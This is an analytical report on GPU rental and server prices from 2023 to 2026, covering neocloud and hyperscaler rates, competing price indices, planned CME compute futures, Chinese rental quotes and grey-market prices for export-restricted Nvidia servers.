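The gap between these figures and the hyperscalers' list prices is much larger, and much of it comes from discounts for commitment. Google's list price of $11.06 falls to $7.67 with a one-year commitment and $4.86 with a three-year commitment. Microsoft's three-year discounts are similar, at about 45% to 56%. Even with the three-year discount, a Google customer still pays far more than the average neocloud customer.

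The discount is even larger for customers who accept interruptions. Microsoft listed spare capacity in its eight-GPU machines at $2.27 per GPU-hour, 82% below its normal price and lower than the neocloud transaction index. But in a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so losing one machine can stop all of them until the developer restarts from a saved copy.

Networking between machines raises the rental price. Lambda charges $3.99 per GPU-hour for a single eight-GPU machine but $5.54 to $6.16 for clusters of 16 or more GPUs, even though cluster customers must commit for between two weeks and a year. Chips in different machines have to exchange results constantly during training, which requires fast, expensive connections. Prices for single machines leave out the cost of these connections, which large training runs need.

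Reliability and location also affect rental prices. On Runpod, the same SXM chip costs 48% more in the Secure Cloud than in the Community Cloud. AWS charges 25% more in northern California than in Virginia.

Finally, large customers negotiate discounts. *What does a B300 cost?* (Compute Desk, 2026) reported that private deals for the B200 averaged $3.82 in April 2026, 27% below the listed price of $5.24. For the B300, the private price was $4.03, 22% below the listed price of $5.20. Compute Desk sells this kind of data and has an interest in showing that list prices are misleading, but its discounts are close to the gap between the two H100 measures in October.

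For a run on thousands of chips, these adjustments partly cancel out. The expensive networking raises the price, but the developer's large order, lasting months, lowers it. Starting from a single-machine price and guessing each adjustment could easily produce an error of 50%. A survey of actual contracts avoids most of that guesswork, although it covers clusters of many different sizes.

### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

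SemiAnalysis has published a history of its three H100 measures. The table shows selected periods, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | | |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
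| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | |

In 2023, demand for the new chip far exceeded supply. The composite index was above $6 in the second half of that year, but customers with one-year contracts paid about $3. A cost estimate for a 2023 model could therefore be twice as high using on-demand prices as using contract prices, even if both assume the same number of hours.

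Prices then fell for about two years as Nvidia delivered more chips and cloud companies competed to rent them out. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* described "meaningful declines" in on-demand prices within one month, before Blackwell chips arrived. By October 2025 the midpoint for a one-year contract was $1.70, 44% below its level in early 2023.

DeepSeek published its assumed rate of $2 in December 2024. One-year H100 contracts outside China cost $1.90 to $2.10 that quarter, while on-demand customers paid about $3. The $2.07 implied by MiniMax's paper in mid-2025 was also within the contract range, though near the top. DeepSeek's rate was reasonable for H100s rented under contract outside China, but it may have been too low for the scarce H800s in China.

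The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, although most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling once Blackwell chips were widely available. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to growing use of AI, especially agents that write software and models that generate images and video. Supply also tightened as memory became several times more expensive, manufacturers raised server prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

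The largest developers made the shortage worse for everyone else by renewing contracts on old chips that might otherwise have returned to the market. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that chips lose value quickly.

The composite index shows almost none of this, moving only from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. An analyst who used it to update a cost estimate would have concluded that renting H100s had become slightly cheaper during a severe shortage. A likely reason is that the index gives weight to hyperscalers, whose prices move slowly. SemiAnalysis says posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

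Neoclouds' list-price increases in the autumn of 2026 fit that pattern. In late May, the Silicon Data and Ornn indices both put the H100 at about $2.64. The transaction index that EconoTimes cites was $2.74 in October, which is only about 4% higher if the indices are comparable. The median advertised price, by contrast, rose 16% between August and November. List prices were probably catching up with an increase that contract customers had already paid in the spring.

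### Blackwell prices and the length of the contract

Rents for the newer chips have risen faster. Sarı's median on-demand price rose from $6.22 in August to $7.99 in November for the B200, and from $7.98 to $9.32 for the B300. Nebius raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 on 1 October and its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a brief report on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

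Customers with longer contracts saw smaller increases. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives these changes from Silicon Data for the B200.

| Type of B200 rental | Change from May to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spot | +28% |
| 12-month contract | +22% |
| 24-month contract | +14% |

The smaller rise in 24-month prices suggests that the market expected part of the increase to be temporary. A 24-month contract covers the same first year as a 12-month contract, plus a second. If both contracts cost the same per hour in May, and the first year now costs 22% more, the second year can have risen by only about 6% for the average increase to be 14%. Newer chips should be available by the second year, and customers would not want to pay a shortage price for old ones.

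An analyst who raised a long contract's price in line with the spot index would therefore have estimated twice the real increase. In a slump, the same method would make the estimated price too low, because spot prices usually fall further than long-contract prices.

In Sarı's data, the median price of a reserved B300, the newest chip, was $5.02, 46% below the on-demand median. The gap for the H100 was only 17%. One possible reason for the B300's larger gap is that customers expect its rents to keep falling during the contract. But the two B300 medians cover different sets of providers, and the reserved one mixes contracts of different lengths, so some of the gap may come from these differences.

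### When two indices disagree

In May 2026, Silicon Data's H100 rental index rose slowly and steadily to $2.64, while Ornn's index for the same chip jumped to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63. News reports of falling GPU rents referred to Ornn's index.

This comparison comes from *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned guide that relies on Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research. The guide attributes the jump in Ornn's index to a narrower sample or simpler averaging, and treats Silicon Data's steadier line as closer to the true price. It offers no evidence about Ornn's sample, and Silicon Data competes with Ornn.

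An index may also be steady because it reacts slowly. Silicon Data's index relies on listings, which often lag behind demand. If customers briefly paid $3.20 to get chips quickly, an index of completed rentals would record the jump, but an index of listings might miss it. A few unusual deals could also produce the same jump, and ruling that out would require knowing the number and size of the transactions behind Ornn's figure.

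Ornn's index for the B200 rose 114%, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. Silicon Data recorded a 24% increase in March. Compute Desk, which also uses private transactions, reported an average of $3.82 for April.

Ornn's starting price of $2.31 an hour for a B200 looks too low to represent the whole market. It was slightly below the midpoint for a one-year H100 contract that month, although a B200 has more than twice the computing speed of an H100. SemiAnalysis meanwhile found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at AWS. Much of the 114% rise may therefore reflect a change in which deals Ornn recorded, in addition to a real increase in prices.

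Using real transactions does not by itself solve this problem. The B300 is a better chip than the B200, but in Compute Desk's data it sometimes cost more and sometimes cost less during its first two months of trading. Compute Desk concludes that buyers and sellers do not know what others are paying, and that averages swing depending on which deals close. When trades are few and their terms differ, one large contract in an expensive region can move the average even if nobody has changed their price.

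It is therefore risky to estimate training costs from a single day's rental price. A training run lasts weeks or months, and averaging an index over that period removes some of the noise. Silicon Data's and Ornn's H100 indices differed by roughly a fifth on the day Ornn's peaked, but their averages over all of spring 2026 must have been much closer.

### The planned futures market

These disagreements have delayed a futures market for computing. A futures contract pays out according to the price at a later date, so an AI developer could use one to protect itself against rising rents. CME Group (2026), the largest American derivatives exchange operator, planned to launch futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on 5 October 2026.

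Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. At an H100 price of $2.74 an hour, it would be worth about $2,000. The contracts settle in cash, so nobody has to deliver any computing, and traders could buy and sell them for months up to three years ahead. Their prices would give analysts a public forecast of rents, which they could use to estimate the cost of future training runs.

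CME needs the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to complete its review first. In August the CFTC published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, lists opaque pricing and market concentration among the obstacles the CFTC identified.

Campbell reported in September, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that CME would not have approval in time for October. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) that the CFTC had extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" questions.

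On 4 November CME agreed to a second delay of 60 days, which moves the earliest possible start to January 2027. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times and The Information, says the CFTC was worried that a few large suppliers could manipulate prices. CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange may list a similar contract during the extension. Intercontinental Exchange, which plans futures on Ornn's index, and the prediction market Kalshi are both preparing competing products.

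The on-demand market is small, so traders could realistically manipulate an index based on it. A trader with a large futures position could move the index by renting or offering a modest number of chips at an unusual price, and gain much more on the futures than the rentals cost. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies could also trade with each other to make it look as if there is demand. Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, which sells an alternative to indices of on-demand and short-term rentals, told the CFTC that such indices were likely to be manipulated.

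The trading firms DRW and Jump Trading back Silicon Data, and both plan to trade the new contracts. Supporters of the market argue that delay also carries risks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the CFTC that without an American futures market, trading could move to scattered platforms or offshore exchanges.

CME's H100 futures contract would settle on Silicon Data's index of neocloud spot prices, not on contract prices, so even a successful futures market would not directly show what a large training run costs. An analyst would still have to estimate the difference between spot and contract prices, which was hard to measure in March 2026 because on-demand H100s had sold out.

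## Rental prices inside China

Chinese companies usually rent AI chips by the month, in complete servers of eight, and pay in yuan with tax included. An analyst has to convert these rents before comparing them with DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour.

### The 2024 comparison of A100 rents

In 2024, the Financial Times found four small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour. Similar servers cost about $10 an hour in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, which summarises the newspaper's report. The hourly price per chip was therefore about 40% lower in China, at about $0.75 compared with $1.25 in the United States.

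Large Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba charged $12 to $24 per server, two to four times as much as small ones. Tom's Hardware says discounts made these rates comparable to Amazon's $15 to $32. But even before discounts, $12 to $24 is lower than Amazon's range, so the two ranges are probably for different machines or rental terms.

The newspaper's sample of four sellers shows that a customer in China could rent A100s cheaply two years after the United States restricted their export. It is much weaker evidence of the typical price, because reporters look for sellers who advertise openly and quote a price to strangers, and those sellers may well be cheaper than the rest. If the newspaper had picked the four at random, there would have been only a 1 in 16 chance that all of them came from the cheaper half of the market.

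The Financial Times took the low prices as a sign of widespread smuggling and a busy resale market. Cheap electricity explains little of the $4 gap. A server with eight A100s draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts, which costs $0.65 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so even free power would close only a sixth of the gap. The large companies avoided smuggled chips, which limited their supply and may be one reason they charged more.

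### The boom and the glut

The H100 was much harder to find. *囤卡三年* (2026), a retrospective on the market from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes delivery times of up to 52 weeks. In 2024, customers competed to rent servers with eight H100s for about 110,000 to 190,000 yuan a month each. These prices were equivalent to $2.65 to $4.58 per GPU-hour at that year's exchange rate of roughly 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

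Huxiu also reports that the median H100 rent rose above $7 an hour in early 2024 and has since fallen to about $3.40. These are probably not Chinese rents. At $7 an hour, a server would rent for about 290,000 yuan a month, far more than the article's figure for China. The $3.40 figure is almost the same as the median on-demand price in AIMultiple's international index in August 2026.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026), which relays Chinese press reports, gives a better measure of the fall in Chinese rents. A source at a cloud-server company said an H100 server had typically cost 50,000 to 60,000 yuan a month, and occasionally 40,000 to 50,000, before the latest increase, which began in October 2025. The typical range was then worth about $1.22 to $1.47 per GPU-hour, so rents had fallen by between 45% and 74% in less than two years.

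Rents fell as many companies with no computing experience bought chips to rent out. One of the first was Hongbo, a lottery-ticket printer whose share price rose almost 600% in 2023. In the first half of 2026, its computing revenue was 51.7 million yuan, down 91% from a year earlier, and its main computing subsidiary had more debts than assets. Demand fell less than this drop suggests, because one large project had supplied most of the revenue in 2025.

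Huxiu cites industry estimates that Chinese AI data centres use about 30% of their capacity on average, and that new clusters of Chinese-made chips in smaller cities use 10% to 22%. One company's rent for low-end machines fell from 30,000 yuan a month to less than 6,000.

### How Shanghai Metals Market measures rents

Until 2026, most public evidence on Chinese chip rents came from scattered reports like these. That year, Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which publishes reference prices for metals, began collecting them every working day.

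SMM launched its first two series, a price index and a range of public list prices, on 3 July (SMM, 2026). Each price's name specifies the chip, its memory, the server type, the region and the billing term, because an A100 rented by the month near Shanghai and one rented on demand in Inner Mongolia are different products. SMM publishes a low, a high and a volume-weighted average for each combination, according to Yicai's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

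It is unclear how far the index reflects completed deals. SMM's launch announcement describes it as based on both transactions and listings, but a note in the same document says the data represent public listing prices. A further "retail" series is explicitly based on public offers, and SMM (2026) warns in its definition that these are not the prices customers actually pay.

The composite index, which SMM started on 21 September, combines several chips in one number. It covers the H100, A100, H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, as well as the RTX 4090, a graphics card made for consumers. SMM (2026) converts each of them into "standard computing units", where one unit is equivalent to one H100, and adjusts the prices to the same terms:

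- a complete server with eight chips, delivered within two weeks
- a lease of at least one month, paid in cash
- value-added tax (VAT), the electricity the chips use and an internet connection of up to 1 gigabit per second included
- hosting, operation and maintenance excluded

On 20 November 2026 the composite stood at 16.535 yuan per card-hour, the Chinese term for a GPU-hour.

The composite depends on how many H100-equivalent units each chip counts for and how much weight it gets, and SMM's announcement gives neither. An Ascend 910B has a little over a third of the peak speed of an H100 and rented for about 2.3 yuan an hour in July. If SMM converted by peak speed, one H100-equivalent unit made of Ascend chips would have cost about 6.3 yuan an hour, half the rent of a real H100. Giving the Ascend more weight would then lower the composite even if every rent stayed the same.

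In practice the composite seems to follow the H100's rental price. CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a financial news site's summary of a broker's report, puts the November rent for an H100 server in the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region at 96,000 yuan a month. That is 16.67 yuan per GPU-hour, within 1% of the composite. The broker may have taken its figure from SMM, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

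### From a monthly server rent to an hourly rate

On 6 August 2026 SMM reported that a data centre in Zhejiang, the province south of Shanghai, was offering a server with eight H100s for 76,000 yuan a month on a lease of at least one year. The conversion takes four steps:

1. 76,000 yuan ÷ 8 chips = 9,500 yuan per chip per month
2. 9,500 ÷ 720 hours = 13.19 yuan per GPU-hour
3. 13.19 ÷ 1.13 = 11.68 yuan before 13% VAT
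4. 11.68 ÷ 6.75 yuan to the dollar = $1.73 per GPU-hour

Including tax, the rent is $1.95. This uses the exchange rate implied by Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), which converted 1.736 billion yuan to $257 million that month. Using the early 2025 rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar would understate the rent by 6%.

The 720-hour figure is based on a 30-day month. SMM uses the same number in its conversions, and an average month of 730 hours would lower the result by only 1.4%. Tax makes a bigger difference. Cloud companies outside China normally quote prices before tax, and a Chinese company can usually deduct the VAT it pays from the VAT it owes on its sales, so the pre-tax rate is the better comparison. SMM's price series include VAT, but SMM does not state in its short news items whether the quotes include it. If the Zhejiang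 quote excludes VAT, the pre-tax rate is $1.95.

Three of SMM's July reports supply more quotes. *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) covers the H100, *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) the Ascend 910B, and *4090 Market Differentiation Evident* (2026) the older A100. The table also includes a cluster of 128 H200 servers in eastern China, which SMM (2026) reported on 3 August. All the hourly rates are converted at 6.75 yuan to the dollar, on the assumption that the quotes include VAT.

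| Server with eight chips | Date in 2026 | Monthly rent (yuan) | Per GPU-hour with VAT | Per GPU-hour before VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, current quote | 6 August | 140,000 | $3.60 | $3.19 |
| H200, 128 servers for three years | 3 August | 120,000 | $3.09 | $2.73 |
| H100, Beijing region | November | 96,000 | $2.47 | $2.19 |
| H100, one-year lease | 6 August | 76,000 | $1.95 | $1.73 |
| H100, suppliers' asking price | 8 July | 75,000–80,000 | $1.93–2.06 | $1.71–1.82 |
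| H100, a regional operator's bid | 8 July | 65,000–68,000 | $1.67–1.75 | $1.48–1.55 |
| Ascend 910B | 3 July | 13,500 | $0.35 | $0.31 |
| A100 with 40 GB of memory | 2 July | 8,500 | $0.22 | $0.19 |

The Zhejiang quote may be lower than the normal market price because it was for a single server. SMM warned in July that data centres often rent out their last few machines cheaply. If a company has 32 servers and a customer takes 30, the rent for the remaining two does not represent the market. SMM (2026) also reported on 24 July that H100 rents had reached a new high, so 76,000 yuan two weeks later looks like the lower end of the range.

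An asking price can also be higher than anyone pays. In early July, suppliers asked 75,000 to 80,000 yuan for an H100 server, while a regional operator offered 65,000 to 68,000. Suppliers generally refused to deal with such buyers. For servers with eight RTX 4090s, SMM had quotes of 6,800 to 8,800 yuan and a completed deal at 7,000, about 10% below the middle of the range. A similar gap for the H100 would lower the hourly rate by almost $0.20.

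The H200 cost 84% more to rent than the H100 in August, although the two have the same computing speed. Part of the difference may be due to an unusually low quote from Zhejiang. The H200 also has more memory, which is valuable for answering users' questions with big models, and demand for this use was growing quickly. For training, where computing speed matters more, H100s would have been much better value if a company could find enough of them.

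### What an H800 costs to rent

DeepSeek and MiniMax trained on the H800, and few rental prices for that chip are public. SMM tracks them by region but shows daily prices only to users who sign in. SMM (2026) reported in a 31 July headline that the highest H800 price in the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region had risen and that subletting had worsened the shortage, but the headline included no figures.

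Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024), written for a Hong Kong scheme that subsidises computing for AI developers, lists a server with eight H800s at HK$320,000 a month. That is $7.12 per GPU-hour, assuming a 720-hour month and 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar. This is more than three times DeepSeek's assumed rate, but it is a poor guide to mainland prices because it is a list price that includes fast networking and storage, and the scheme is meant to spare users from paying it in full.

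Rents for the H100 are a better guide for the H800, since the two chips have the same computing speed. The H800's slower links make it less useful for large training runs, which should lower its rent. But Chinese companies could buy H800s legally in 2023, so companies that avoid smuggled chips, as the large Chinese clouds do, might pay as much to rent an H800 as others pay for an H100. A reasonable estimate of the H800's rent in the summer of 2026 is the H100's range of about $1.70 to $2.10, depending on how the quotes treat tax.

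DeepSeek published its paper in December 2024, about halfway between the peak in rents in early 2024 and the low of October 2025. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, $2 per GPU-hour is about 83,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip server. If H100 rents fell in a straight line from the middle of the 2024 range (150,000 yuan) to the middle of the 2025 range (55,000 yuan), they would have been about 102,500 yuan that December, or $2.47 per GPU-hour with VAT and $2.19 without it. Without VAT, the low ends of both ranges give $1.71 and the high ends give $2.67.

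This method is crude. It assumes that rents fell in a straight line, which they rarely do, that the older quotes included VAT, and that the H800 rented for the same price as the H100. Still, it puts DeepSeek's $2 well within the likely range of Chinese market rents at the time. Ant Group's 27.5 yuan comes to 158,400 yuan a month for an eight-chip server. That was a normal H100 rent in 2024 but probably too high by the time Ant published its paper in March 2025. Ant may have used an old price, or the rent for a shorter lease or a better service.

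Few customers could have rented a cluster the size of DeepSeek's, which had 2,048 chips in 256 servers, at any of these rates. When two buyers each asked for 128 H100 servers in July 2026, a Chinese computing company told SMM that no single supplier could deliver that many in one cluster. SMM doubted that the buyers needed so many. But because large clusters are scarce, the rent per chip for a single server may be well below the cost per chip of adding a thousand connected chips.

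SMM's standard terms also leave out the fast network that connects servers during training. For servers with RTX 5090s, another consumer card, a data centre in southern China charged 11,500 yuan a month in rent and an extra 1,000 yuan, or about 9%, for such a network. The same percentage would add about $0.16 to the pre-tax H100 rate from Zhejiang, and H100 clusters often use more expensive equipment.

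### Chinese and foreign rents compared

Comparing one-year contracts requires a foreign price from the same period. CFi.CN's *算力租赁量价齐升 估值重估窗口已开启* (2026), a summary of another broker's report, reported in July that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.77 to $2.40. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' survey was also $2.40 in April, so the July figure may have been three months old. There is no one-year price for November, so the last row of the table uses SMM's composite and the October index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which both cover shorter leases.

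| Date | Chinese H100 rent with VAT | Before VAT | Foreign rent | Chinese rent before VAT compared with foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.34 | $1.19 | $1.70, one-year contract | 30% lower |
| August 2026 | $1.95 | $1.73 | $2.40, one-year contract | 28% lower |
| November 2026 | $2.45 | $2.17 | $2.74, completed rentals | 21% lower |

These figures suggest that H100s are cheaper to rent in China, though by less than the 40% that the Financial Times found for the A100. The difference also depends on what the rent includes. If the Chinese quotes excluded VAT after all, the gaps would be 21%, 19% and 11%.

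Differences in service could account for much of the rest. SemiAnalysis surveys contracts for clusters, which include the networking that SMM's standard leaves out. Chinese rents may also exclude the cost of data-centre space. TrendForce reports that H100 rents in China rose 20% to 30% between October 2025 and April 2026, and that servers cost 80,000 to 90,000 yuan a month "including rack costs". That increase would raise the earlier rent of 50,000 to 60,000 yuan to only 60,000 to 78,000. Rack costs of about 16,000 yuan a month would explain the difference, taking the middle of each range.

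SMM's standard terms exclude "hosting", which could mean rack space or only the work of running the servers. If customers had to add 16,000 yuan to the Zhejiang quote, the pre-tax rate would rise from $1.73 to about $2.09, 13% below the foreign contract price. Adding a fast network would narrow the gap further. The Chinese discount on an H100 cluster ready for training is therefore probably small, and may not exist.

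The quotes make a large Chinese premium unlikely in 2026, which is surprising for a chip that Nvidia cannot freely sell there. There probably was one in 2024, when even the lower end of the Chinese range, $2.65, was above the $2.20 to $2.50 that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year contracts in the second quarter. VAT accounts for some of that difference. The glut then pushed Chinese rents down at least as far as foreign ones.

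Chinese rents have since been catching up. According to CFi.CN, renting an H100 server in the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region cost 65,000 yuan in June 2026 and 96,000 in November, an increase of 48%. The June figure seems low, since suppliers elsewhere were asking 75,000 to 80,000 yuan in early July. Measured from those asking prices, the increase is 20% to 28%. H100 indices outside China rose only about 4% between late May and October.

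An analyst pricing a Chinese training run in late 2026 should therefore not apply a fixed discount to foreign rents. Chinese companies that rent abroad face another set of prices, which SMM began tracking in a separate Southeast Asian series in September (SMM, 2026).

### How shortage and idle chips coexist

Reports of idle Chinese data centres often appear in the same month as reports of a severe shortage, and both can be accurate. Huxiu's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026) described a seller's market in August, where customers had to sign contracts of one to three years to get the best chips. Two months later, the same site published the account of data centres running at 30% of capacity.

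Much of the idle capacity consists of chips that customers do not want. SMM called the Ascend 910B2, a version of the 910B, a "buyer's market" even as its successor, the 910C, was scarce. The rent was already low, and cutting it further would not have solved the problem, because interested companies wanted to connect the chips to clusters in their own data centres and the operator could not easily move them from another location.

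Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, described three mismatches in the sector at the SMM conference in November. First, training needs large clusters, while answering users' questions takes small groups of chips. Second, demand varies by hour, but providers do not charge less at quiet times. Third, places with cheap electricity have few customers, and places with many customers lack power.

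Location probably matters less for training than for answering users, because a training run does not have to respond quickly. The type of chip evidently mattered more than location in July, when a supplier in Inner Mongolia asked 80,000 yuan for an H100 server, the top of the national range, even though Huxiu would expect idle machines there.

Low utilisation figures also do not show how many chips are available to rent. Zheng distinguished between chips installed in a data centre, chips allocated to customers and chips doing useful work. A company that rents 1,000 chips for a year and keeps 300 of them busy has a utilisation of 30%, but the other 700 are not on the market. Companies that fear a shortage have a reason to hold on to idle chips, and doing so makes the shortage worse.

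Huxiu, citing the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reports that demand for AI computing rose 417% while supply rose 128%. Yet the rental market grew by only 62% in value in the first quarter, so the demand figure probably measures something other than chips that customers were ready to pay for, perhaps the amount of text that AI models process.

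The gap is clearest between large companies and small owners. TMTPost's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了* reported in December 2026 that online videos about becoming a "cyber landlord" were encouraging individuals to buy consumer graphics cards to rent out. The operator of a small data centre in the western region of Ningxia took in about 100,000 yuan a month even with every machine rented, but spent 110,000. Tencent's president said at the time that the company was short of both rented computing power and its own.

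TMTPost also says that rents for Nvidia chips on multi-year leases had fallen by nearly 40% since June, which seems to contradict the rise in H100 rents. It gives this figure when describing a manufacturer that cancelled an order for 128 servers costing nearly 7 million yuan each, more than twice the reported value of an H200 server. The fall may therefore apply to newer chips, or only to the longest leases. For a training run on H100s or H800s, quotes for those chips are better evidence, and a general report of falling Chinese rents does not justify lowering the hourly rate.

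## Purchase prices in China under export controls

In China, the price of the best servers rose much faster than hourly rents in 2026, though higher purchase prices for chips should eventually raise rents. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan there in late 2025. By late November 2026, traders were asking up to roughly 23 million yuan ($3.4 million), while a similar server in the United States cost perhaps $600,000.

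Nvidia cannot legally sell B300s to China, so B300 prices there are grey-market prices, which traders charge for chips that reached the country without permission. Legal prices exist only for chips that American rules allowed at the time, such as the H20.

### How journalists collect grey-market prices

Most of the evidence comes from journalists who asked traders what they charge. According to TechPowerUp, Reuters reporters did this in 2023 at SEG Plaza, a Shenzhen skyscraper with electronics shops on its lower floors. Traders have little reason to hide, since Chinese law allows them to resell these chips. In July 2025 the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* described open advertisements for H100s and H200s on Chinese social media. One distributor said there was no shortage.

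Other reports rely on anonymous people in the industry. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), a Reuters story from 30 April, cites four sources for the Chinese price. The fuller version in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributes the American price to only two of them. In June, the Financial Times interviewed several chip traders for an article that OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarises.

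Documents can be better evidence than price quotes because some record what a buyer agreed to pay. One trader showed the New York Times evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth $103 million in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. The Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings in its 2025 investigation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs*.

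Tender documents from Chinese public bodies are another source of evidence on chip purchases. TechCentral's *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) describes tenders for small batches of chips bought by military bodies, research institutes and universities. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A tender may state a price, but a university buying a few chips probably pays more per chip than a company ordering hundreds.

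American court cases cover the largest deals, but the amounts in them are often the manufacturer's prices. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times higher. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. A price per chip calculated from that amount would probably be lower than what Chinese customers paid. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of the servers to China.

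Government trade records are more useful for counting chips than for pricing them, though they miss many chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of records and warned that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low because it included only chips named explicitly in the documents.

### How these prices can mislead

Asking prices are especially unreliable when the seller has no stock. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, gives a price of $3 million for a B300 server in early December. But a Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock. The $3 million may be what a trader would ask for finding one, and few or no servers may have sold at that price.

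Reports also tend to quote the top of the range. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which covers the Financial Times article from June, says that servers with A100s rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. Comparing a typical earlier price with the highest later one exaggerates the increase. If a typical server cost 450,000 yuan in June, the increase was 125% rather than 200%.

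Some of the apparent increase may also come from comparing different machines, because Nvidia made the A100 with either 40 or 80 GB of memory. At SMM's July rent of 8,500 yuan a month for a server with the 40 GB version, a buyer who paid 600,000 yuan would need almost six years to earn the money back, even with free electricity, so the highest prices were probably for the 80 GB version.

Nvidia offers no support or repairs for restricted chips in China, so a trader's price may include spare parts or the trader's own guarantee. Two quotes for the same server can differ for this reason alone.

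Reuters and the Financial Times both give a price of about 4 million yuan for a B300 server in late 2025, but they may have spoken to some of the same traders, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Traders also benefit when customers expect prices to rise, because those customers are more likely to buy quickly.

Currency conversions add errors. Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in another. The correct figure is about $88,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by one conversion in TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

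### Prices by chip and date

The prices below are in the currency of the original report, and each server has eight chips. The B200 price comes from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, and the H200 price from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. The November B300 prices come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026), and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

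| Hardware | Date | Price in China | Comparison price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, one chip | 2024 to April 2025 | About $12,000 (legal) | None, as Nvidia made it for China |
| H100 class, one chip | April 2024 | About $50,000 | About $25,000 from the manufacturer |
| B200 server | July 2025 | 3–3.5 million yuan | About a third less in the US |
| H200 server | January 2026 | $330,000 | $220,000, official price in China |
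| A100 server | Late 2025 | 200,000 yuan | |
| A100 server | June 2026 | Up to 600,000 yuan | |
| RTX 6000 Pro, one card | Early 2026 | 50,000 yuan | |
| RTX 6000 Pro, one card | June 2026 | Up to 130,000 yuan | |
| B300 server | Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 in the US |
| B300 server | April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $550,000 in the US |
| B300 server | June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | About $400,000 in the US |
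| B300 server | 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | |
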